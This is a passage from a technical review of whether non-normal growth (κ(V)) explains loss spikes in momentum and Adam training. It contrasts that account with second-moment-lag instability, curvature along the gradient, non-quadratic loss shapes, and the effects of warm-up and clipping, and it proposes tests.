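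The table is also evidence against using κ(V) to measure severity, because past the limit κ(V) falls as the instability gets worse. κ(V) is 37 both at a curvature of 23.2, where swings grow by 77% per step, and at a curvature of about 19.3, where all perturbations eventually decay.

Small curvatures can also raise κ(V). The other merging curvature is about 0.0146, and any curvature between roughly 0.0128 and 0.0165 gives a κ(V) of at least 10. Within half a percent of the merging value, κ(V) is at least 50. A network with so many nearly flat directions could easily have one with a curvature in this range, and starting from rest along that direction never raises the loss. This may explain the isolated peak near step 500 of the main run, when the loss was falling steadily. Ghosh interprets that peak as a close approach to an exceptional point, which is possible with momentum, but it did not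 cause a spike.

The method of computing κ(V) may also have inflated it. When several eigenvalues are equal, as they are for exactly flat directions, their eigenvectors are not unique, and a general-purpose routine for non-symmetric matrices may return some that are nearly parallel. Computing κ(V) from the Hessian's eigenvalues and the 2 × 2 blocks would avoid this.

The jumps in loss during the main run are still compatible with Ghosh's conjecture. The spectral radius never exceeded 1.04 at any measured step, so the sharpness was never more than 0.14% above the limit. Instability that weak takes 18 steps to double a swing, yet the loss repeatedly jumped from near zero to between 2 and 12. Temporary growth just below the limit can raise the loss from rest by a factor of up to almost 361, and curvature that varies from step to step can sustain growth even farther below the limit.

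The sharpness may also have briefly exceeded the limit without being recorded, because Ghosh measured only every fifth step. Four steps at 5% above the limit would enlarge a swing almost fivefold, and all four could fall between two measurements. The published figures do not show which of these happened.

Cohen and colleagues have indirect evidence that temporary growth can matter in a real network. When they trained an image network using Adam with extremely small step sizes, the preconditioned sharpness stopped rising before it reached its limit. After they froze the preconditioner at step 6,000, the sharpness quickly rose to the limit. They propose that momentum generates large gradients even while it is stable, and that these gradients keep enlarging the preconditioner. They showed this temporary growth on a one-parameter quadratic but did not measure it in the network. In this case the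 growth would hold the sharpness down rather than cause a spike.

### The one-parameter example

Ghosh illustrates the theory using momentum on the loss ½λθ², with λ = 5 and the same η and β as in the main run. The update matrix is

```
J = | 0.1   −0.162 |
    | 5      0.9   |
```

Both eigenvalues have absolute value √0.9, or about 0.949. Ghosh reports an eigenvector condition number κ(V) of about 34 and a norm of 5.1 after one step, and concludes that a stable system can amplify perturbations substantially.

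The norm is correct, but κ(V) is 6.2. The eigenvectors are (1, y) and its complex conjugate, with y = (0.1 − μ)/0.162 and |y|² = 5/0.162 = 30.9. Their normalised inner product has absolute value c = |1 + y²|/(1 + |y|²) = 0.950, so κ(V) = √((1 + c)/(1 − c)) = 6.2.

Most of the remaining growth comes from the units. Ghosh attributes the non-normality to the mismatch between the off-diagonal entries, whose sizes differ by a factor of 31. If we measure velocity by the displacement it causes in one step, ηv, the matrix becomes

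```
J′ = | 0.1   −0.9 |
     | 0.9    0.9 |
```

The mismatch is gone, although the parameters follow exactly the same path. κ(V) falls to 1.6 and the norm after one step falls to 1.4. The matrix is still mildly non-normal because its diagonal entries differ.

The loss is not amplified when the run starts from rest. The parameter goes from θ = 1 to 0.1, −0.8, −0.89, −0.17 and 0.63, and the loss never returns to its starting value. However, Ghosh's spike rule would flag this run at step 2. The loss falls to 1% of its starting value at step 1, when the parameter happens to be near the minimum, then rises to 64% at step 2 and 79% at step 3. The rule therefore cannot distinguish instability from the normal oscillation of momentum, which Danilova and colleagues describe for stable quadratics.

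Normal oscillation cannot explain all of Ghosh's spikes, though. With β = 0.9 and a fixed curvature of 5, the oscillation's peak loss shrinks by about 10% per step, so by step 60 it would be below 1% of its starting value. Any large spike near the end of the unstable phase must have another cause.

### The precursor theorem

As explained earlier, the theorem behind the proposed warning signal wrongly uses an upper bound on growth as a condition for growth. Its critical step, log κ(V) / log(1/ρ(J)) rounded up, is the step at which the bound begins to rule out growth, not the step at which growth begins. In the one-parameter example, the formula gives step 67 with Ghosh's κ(V) of 34 and step 35 with the correct value, but the norm in the original units peaks at step 1.

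The formula does not apply to the network runs. When the spectral radius is exactly one, the denominator is zero and the critical step is infinite, and the theorem does not cover a spectral radius above one. So the bound never rules out growth in these runs, even when κ(V) is only slightly above one.

The theorem also cannot support the claim that κ(V) gives a signal before the spectral radius reaches one. It concerns powers of one fixed matrix, whose spectral radius never changes. Whether a later update matrix has a spectral radius above one depends on how the Hessian changes during training, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

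### The Adam run

Under Adam, κ(V) showed no consistent pattern before the early spikes. The spectral radius of the matrix without momentum climbed to 33. Ghosh attributes this to the preconditioner M changing too fast for the frozen approximation. As calculated earlier, training can also be stable at a radius of 33 once momentum is included.

Ghosh's criterion also counts against the explanation. The approximation should hold when the relative change in M per step is much smaller than 1/η, which is 10 in this run. With β₂ = 0.999, the entries of M cannot shrink by more than about 1% per step at step 50, or about 0.1% at step 600. The loss was below 0.01 from step 50 onward, and the spectral radius kept climbing.

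A shrinking M accounts for much of the climb. Fong and Yang describe a feedback in which the gradients shrink while Adam is below its stability limit, the running average of squared gradients decays, and the preconditioned curvature rises towards the limit. If the gradients were negligible after step 50, the entries of M would fall to a quarter of their size by step 600, which would quadruple the preconditioned curvature even if the Hessian did not change.

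This explanation could be tested by continuing the run. The spectral radius of the momentum-free matrix should level off near 37, where ησ reaches 38, and the loss might begin to oscillate there. Ghosh suggests applying κ(V) to Adam after about step 100, when M has settled. The published run already includes 500 such steps, but the loss is so low during them that there is little to predict.

### What would settle the question

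To show that non-normal growth causes spikes, an experiment has to produce spikes while the eigenvalues for every direction of positive curvature have magnitude below one. The spectral radius of the whole matrix can't confirm this because flat directions hold it at one. Someone repeating Ghosh's experiment should instead report the sharpness at every step as a percentage of 2(1 + β)/η, accurately enough to tell 99.9% from 100.1%.

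One could then test the cause of an individual spike directly by saving the parameters and velocity a few steps before it, replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation at that point, and running the same optimiser on the quadratic, leaving out directions of negative curvature. If the loss on the quadratic rises about as far as the real loss did and then decays, temporary growth is enough to explain the spike. If it diverges, the cause is ordinary instability. If it hardly rises, the spike must depend on changes in the curvature or on the directions left out.

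Testing κ(V) as a warning signal is a separate matter and would require many runs, some with spikes and some without, and alarm levels fixed in advance so that false alarms count too. The test should compare κ(V) with sharpness measured against the correct limit and, for Adam, also with the curvature along the gradient, which Bai and colleagues propose as a spike detector. Fong and Yang found that a similar quantity stayed near its threshold in several kinds of network, even when the preconditioned sharpness was far above its own threshold.

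*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) is an example of such a test. Li studied attention matrices, which mix information between words inside a language model, and set the criteria for success before the analysis. The Kreiss constant was √n for every matrix of n words, whether it came from a trained model or from randomly shuffled values, because each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. Li therefore removed the part that this rule determines and compared what was left with the shuffled matrices. Pseudospectral measures then predicted some properties better than eigenvalues did, but no measure of either kind predicted which parts of the model mattered most to its output. For momentum, the equivalent control is the κ(V) that follows from the sharpness alone.

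Li mentions in one sentence that others have applied pseudospectral tools to optimisers but does not test that work. As of early December 2026, Ghosh's experiment appears to have no published replication or reply.

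## Measurement in larger networks: what precedes a loss spike

The main alternative to non-normal growth as an explanation for loss spikes is ordinary instability, in which the eigenvalues cross their limit before a spike and the loss rises because they stay past it for many steps. Bai and colleagues argue for this explanation in detail for Adam, using training runs on models ranging from a single parameter to a language model with 187 million parameters. They attribute the crossing to s, the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale its steps.

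### How the average falls behind

When gradients shrink, s decays, which pushes the preconditioned sharpness up towards its limit (38/η for β₁ = 0.9). Once the gradients are much smaller than √s, they contribute almost nothing to s, so √s decays by a factor of about √β₂ per step and the preconditioned sharpness rises past the limit.

The gradients then start to grow. With one parameter, s rises only when g² is greater than s, so for a while s keeps falling and the preconditioned sharpness keeps rising, even though the run is already unstable. Once g² exceeds s, s rises quickly and the steps get smaller. The preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

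Bai and colleagues show this on the loss ½θ² with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at step 782, and s kept decaying until step 845. If √s shrank by 0.5% at each of those 63 steps, as their fit indicates, the preconditioned sharpness ended up 37% above the limit. At that level, each step with s frozen would triple the size of the oscillation. Growth compounded over the interval is around 10¹⁹-fold, which is plausible because the error had been shrinking for hundreds of steps beforehand. Temporary growth from rest cannot exceed 19-fold at β₁ = 0.9, so ordinary instability accounts for nearly all the rise.

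With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the average followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated. Bai and colleagues also prove that the full cycle of decline, crossing, growth and recovery happens on this loss without momentum if β₂ is close enough to one. Without momentum, the frozen update matrix is a single number, which cannot be non-normal, so a spike does not require that matrix to be non-normal. A second theorem shows that shrinking the step size as a power of the step number does not always prevent the crossing.

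### The same sequence in networks

Their small network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and learned a function of 50 variables from 200 examples, using full-batch Adam with β₂ = 0.999. The sharpness of the loss soon levelled off, but the preconditioned sharpness kept rising as s decayed. It crossed the limit at step 179. The loss began to spike at step 184 and began to fall again at step 206.

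The next test used a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with about 10 million parameters, trained on synthetic sequences in random batches. The loss spiked seven times, and before each spike, s for the input embeddings and for some of the attention weights decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This is almost exactly β₂, as happens when new gradients are negligible. The 187-million-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens of text, also spiked repeatedly. Bai and colleagues closely examined one spike between steps 14,250 and 14,400 and again found that gradients in some layers had become very small beforehand.

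Retraining the 10-million-parameter model with β₂ = 0.9 reduced its loss spikes, and lowering β₂ to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes less frequent in the larger model. In the small network, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 at step 184 removed the spike, because Adam's divisor can't fall below ε. Using the larger ε from the start also helped, although it can slow convergence.

These interventions are good evidence that the second average matters, but they don't rule out non-normal growth. Both changes keep the preconditioned sharpness lower, and temporary growth under momentum is large only near the limit, so both explanations predict fewer spikes.

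A less prominent experiment by Bai and colleagues distinguishes better between the explanations. They trained a small network on the same kind of task without momentum (β₁ = 0) and found that larger values of β₂ gave more pronounced spikes. As shown earlier, without momentum, non-normal growth cannot raise a quadratic loss while the eigenvalues are within their limit, so it could contribute to these spikes only indirectly.

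With momentum, non-normal growth and ordinary instability overlap around the point where the preconditioned sharpness crosses the stability limit. At β₂ = 0.999 and with negligible gradients, the preconditioned sharpness rises by 0.05% per step, so it spends about 20 steps in the last 1% below the limit. In that range, the loss can temporarily rise by a factor of a hundred or more. Non-normal growth could therefore help start a spike that ordinary instability then sustains, but the published measurements do not separate the two contributions.

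### Why crossing the limit does not time the spike

The loss can keep falling after one direction becomes unstable, because it may still be falling along the others. For example, plain gradient descent with η = 0.02 is stable only for curvatures below 100. On a quadratic with curvatures 110 and 10, each step multiplies the gradient component in the steep direction by −1.2 and the other component by 0.8. If the steep direction starts with 1% of the squared gradient, the loss falls for nine steps and rises on the tenth, when the steep direction has more than 90% of the squared gradient. The update matrix here is symmetric, and therefore normal, so a delay between crossing the stability limit and the loss spike is not a sign of non-normality.

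Bai and colleagues therefore propose to measure the curvature along the gradient:

λ_grad = gᵀHg / gᵀg

This is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient along each eigenvector. In the example, it passes 100 exactly when the loss is about to rise. For gradient descent on any smooth loss, they prove that a step raises the loss if and only if this quantity exceeds 2/η, with H replaced by a weighted average of the Hessian along the step.

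In a network of 20 hidden units trained with gradient descent, the sharpness exceeded the limit at step 416 without a spike in the loss. The loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. Under Adam, the same network had seven spikes, while the preconditioned sharpness exceeded its limit ten times. The curvature along Adam's actual update predicted spikes less well, because momentum delays the update's response and the loss had already spiked by the time this curvature crossed its limit.

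Random batches make the curvature along the gradient noisy, so for the 10-million-parameter transformer, Bai and colleagues took its minimum over three consecutive steps. This matched all seven spikes, but it isn't a forecast, because the value for step t uses step t + 1. They also devised the rule after seeing that brief crossings in this run did not lead to spikes, so it still needs testing on new runs.

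### The predictor under Adam

For Adam, Bai and colleagues replace H in the formula with the preconditioned Hessian, M⁻¹H, multiplied by a factor for momentum. In their appendix, they prove the criterion only for gradient descent and call the Adam version a natural extension. But M⁻¹H is usually not symmetric, so gᵀM⁻¹Hg / gᵀg can exceed its largest eigenvalue.

In the two-parameter example used earlier for Adam-type scaling, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H are 1.8 and 0.2, but the formula gives 5.04 for the gradient (1, 1). At η = 1 without momentum, the limit is 2, so the predictor signals a spike, yet the loss falls by 36% in that step. The predictor can also miss a rise in the loss, as it does at η = 3 with the gradient (1, −1), where the formula gives −3.04.

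Fong and Yang's measure W, from the exact test described earlier, avoids the problem because it is a true average of the eigenvalues. Their active curvature is W with the Hessian taken at the current point and a factor for momentum. For the gradient (1, 1) it is 1.16, and the loss falls as expected.

The flawed version probably worked so well because the two measures should agree once a spike is under way. When one unstable direction dominates the gradient, both depend only on that direction's eigenvalue. They can disagree before the spike, when a warning would be useful. A false alarm from the plain formula would be an effect of non-normality on the measurement rather than on the loss.

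The preconditioned sharpness can stay well above its limit while the active curvature stays near its own threshold, because sharp directions with almost no gradient can dominate the largest eigenvalue without affecting the loss. In an image network that Fong and Yang trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this gap was widest without momentum.

At the threshold, consecutive gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions, including in GPT-2 medium, an older language model, trained on 64 fixed sequences. The loss could still fall smoothly while this happened, so a spike requires something more than persistent oscillation, such as the lag in the second average.

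### When the Hessian describes less than one step

Both explanations rely on a quadratic approximation. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, tested where it fails by mapping which combinations of β₁ and β₂ produce spikes. They used six small settings, including transformers that learn modular arithmetic, image classifiers and a character-level language model. In each one, a boundary close to the form

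1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁)

separated runs with repeated spikes from runs without them. The spikes were on the side with larger β₂, in agreement with Bai and colleagues' interventions.

On a one-parameter quadratic, however, 1 − β₂ at the boundary is roughly proportional to the cube of 1 − β₁. At the ordinary setting of β₁ = 0.9, the fitted boundary is at β₂ ≈ 0.987 on the quadratic and at β₂ ≈ 0.73 for the transformer that learns modular division. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, a common choice for language models, would stop repeated spikes on the quadratic but not in that transformer.

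Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. When a classifier is confident and correct, its loss is approximately a sum of exponentials, one for each wrong answer. Along a line through the minimum, a displacement x multiplies each term by eᵃˣ, where a is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer shrinks. If these rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σₐ, the relative rise in loss is

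exp((σₐx)²/2) − 1

The Hessian predicts that the loss at distance x rises by only (σₐx)²/2. Just before a spike in the modular-division run, 1/σₐ was about 4.35 × 10⁻⁶, and a typical update moved the parameters by 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same units. With these values, the full formula gives a rise in loss 1.8 times the Hessian's prediction one update away and about 16 times its prediction two updates away. In the steep part of the measured loss, the rise was roughly proportional to distance to the power 10.9, instead of 2, before flattening farther away.

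A one-parameter loss with such an exponent reproduces the linear boundary, but the formula for C is an empirical fit and only roughly accurate. For modular division at β₁ = 0.9, the formula predicts a boundary at 1 − β₂ = 0.37, compared with the 0.27 found in training.

These results weaken the case for any stability measure that uses the Hessian at a single point. In this regime, an eigenvalue test can still detect the onset of a spike, but neither the eigenvalues nor κ(V) can predict its height.

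Other mechanisms do not depend on the second average. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes some spikes to combining weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, with normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network to a standard size. Tang and colleagues also cite work that attributes spikes in low-precision training to numerical error. So a spike that occurs while Adam's eigenvalues are within the limit isn't necessarily caused by non-normal growth.

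### Eigenvalues from layer to layer

Kim and colleagues measured non-normality in large networks, but in a different system. They passed a batch of inputs through a transformer before training, recorded the signal at each layer, and fitted matrices that map the signal at one layer to the signal at the next. They then computed the share of each matrix's eigenvalues with absolute value between 0.90 and 1.05. They argue that a layer with a large share of eigenvalues in this range barely damps signals, so disturbances persist through the network.

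This share predicted which runs would diverge, with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other scores from the same comparison suggest that non-normality added nothing:

| Measured before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of eigenvalues near one | 0.995 |
| The same share multiplied by log κ(V) | 0.873 |
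| Spectral radius | 0.845 |
| κ(V) | 0.687 |

κ(V) alone does better than chance, but multiplying by its logarithm made the best predictor worse. Multiplication is a crude way to combine two measures, and a regression on both would be a fairer test of whether κ(V) adds information. The method also computes the Kreiss constant, for which Kim and colleagues report no AUROC.

Even the AUROC of 0.995 is less informative than it looks, because the eigenvalues may do little more than identify which networks lack normalisation layers. Of the 214 runs compared, 84 had no normalisation layers, and all 81 divergences were among these. Checking only whether a network has normalisation layers would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.989.

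Growth across depth also differs from growth across training steps. A layer matrix acts on the signal inside the network while the parameters stay fixed. An update matrix acts on a perturbation of the parameters and the optimiser's memory. Under plain gradient descent, the update matrix is symmetric, and therefore normal, even when the layers are highly non-normal. Strong amplification across layers can increase the curvature of the loss, but this affects training through the Hessian's eigenvalues.

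The networks with normalisation had average spectral radii between 2.2 and 7.5, depending on the layer, and never diverged, while those without it averaged 1.11 and nearly always diverged. Kim and colleagues' text also gives 1.11 as κ(V) for the networks without normalisation, which would make the layers almost normal. This may be a slip, because their results table lists 1.11 as the spectral radius.

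The proposed remedy is a training penalty that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and keeps the share of eigenvalues near one at a target level. In 24 runs without normalisation and with large step sizes, it cut divergences from 16 to 3. The penalty acts on the sizes of the eigenvalues, not the angles between eigenvectors, so its success is no evidence about non-normality either.

### Warm-up and gradient clipping

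Two standard precautions against instability are warm-up, which starts with a small step size and increases it gradually, and gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set length c. Ghosh suggests, as an untested interpretation, that both work by limiting non-normal growth. Warm-up would delay the period in which κ(V) grows rapidly, and clipping would keep amplified perturbations too small to trigger nonlinear effects.

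The argument about warm-up has a mathematical problem. Without momentum, Adam's update matrix is I − ηM⁻¹H, which has the same eigenvectors as M⁻¹H for every η, so changing the step size has no direct effect on κ(V). With momentum, a smaller step size can increase κ(V). In Ghosh's one-parameter example, κ(V) is 6.2 at η = 0.18 and about 23 at η = 0.01. In a network, κ(V) is a maximum over all directions, so warm-up could raise or lower it.

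Warm-up reduces temporary growth in the loss along steep directions because it keeps them far from the stability limit. But ordinary instability predicts the same effect for a simpler reason, which is that a smaller η raises the limit. Adam also needs small steps at the start because its bias correction makes the limit ten times tighter on the first step.

The only direct observation of κ(V) under warm-up comes from Ghosh's warm-started runs of the 241-parameter network. The sharp spikes disappeared in these runs, but κ(V) stayed between 30 and 100, above its calm level in the main run. If warm-up worked by lowering κ(V), κ(V) should have been lower.

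Clipping also has a simpler explanation. A clipped step is a gradient step with step size ηc/‖g‖ instead of η, so large gradients automatically get a smaller step size. Clipping does not reduce non-normality and can create it. For plain gradient descent, differentiating the clipped step gives

J = I − (ηc/‖g‖)(I − uuᵀ)H, where u = g/‖g‖

This matrix is symmetric only if the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian, so clipping any other gradient makes a normal update matrix non-normal. Ghosh's suggestion could still be right in the weaker sense that clipping limits the damage once a perturbation has grown, but clipping would do that whatever caused the growth.

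Under the second-moment-lag account, clipping should not prevent the instability from starting, because it starts while gradients are small and clipping is inactive. Later, clipping would even limit the large gradients that bring s back up. Bai and colleagues' 187-million-parameter model spiked despite warm-up over the first 10% of training and clipping at length 1, which is consistent with this account. There was no matching run without warm-up and clipping, so they may still have prevented some spikes or made others smaller.

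In Kim and colleagues' 24 runs with large step sizes and no normalisation, divergences fell from 16 to 14 with clipping at 1.0 and to 12 with clipping at 0.5. Chance could easily produce differences of that size.

A useful experiment would compare runs with and without warm-up at the same ratio of sharpness to its limit. Non-normality has some explanatory value beyond that ratio if the run with lower measured growth spikes less, and none if both runs spike equally.

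### The cost of measuring

Ghosh could compute κ(V) directly because the network was tiny. For 187 million parameters, the Hessian alone has about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, or 140 petabytes at four bytes each, and the computation needed to find all its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the parameter count. Ghosh hopes that randomised methods could estimate the extreme singular values of V with little computation in networks of up to a million parameters. But these methods need to multiply vectors by V and V⁻¹, and the main difficulty is obtaining V.

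Measuring curvature along a given direction takes far less computation. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, and automatic differentiation computes it in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes, without forming H. Curvature along the gradient needs one such product, as does Fong and Yang's corrected version.

The preconditioned sharpness is computed by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the preconditioned Hessian, and Bai and colleagues report that this typically converges in 5 to 10 products. The symmetric form M^(−1/2)HM^(−1/2) is better for this, because a small error in the vector then has only a second-order effect on the estimated eigenvalue. Distinguishing a sharpness at 99.9% of the stability limit from one at 100.1% would probably take more than 5 to 10 products.

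One can measure temporary growth directly, without computing eigenvectors, by following a single perturbation through the run. Each step needs one Hessian–vector product to update the perturbation of the parameters, the velocity and, for Adam, the running average of squared gradients. The result includes the effects of changing batches and curvature, which no calculation from a single update matrix can capture. Paired runs like those described earlier are even simpler, but the perturbation must be large enough to stand out from rounding error and small enough for the response to remain linear.

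A random perturbation would mostly miss the few directions that grow. Repeatedly applying the update matrices from a window of steps, then their transposes in reverse order, converges to the perturbation that grows the most over that window. Its growth factor is the norm of the product of the update matrices. For a window of 100 steps, ten rounds take about 2,000 Hessian–vector products. Bai and colleagues ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card, so a test like this should be feasible around each of the seven spikes in their 10-million-parameter transformer.
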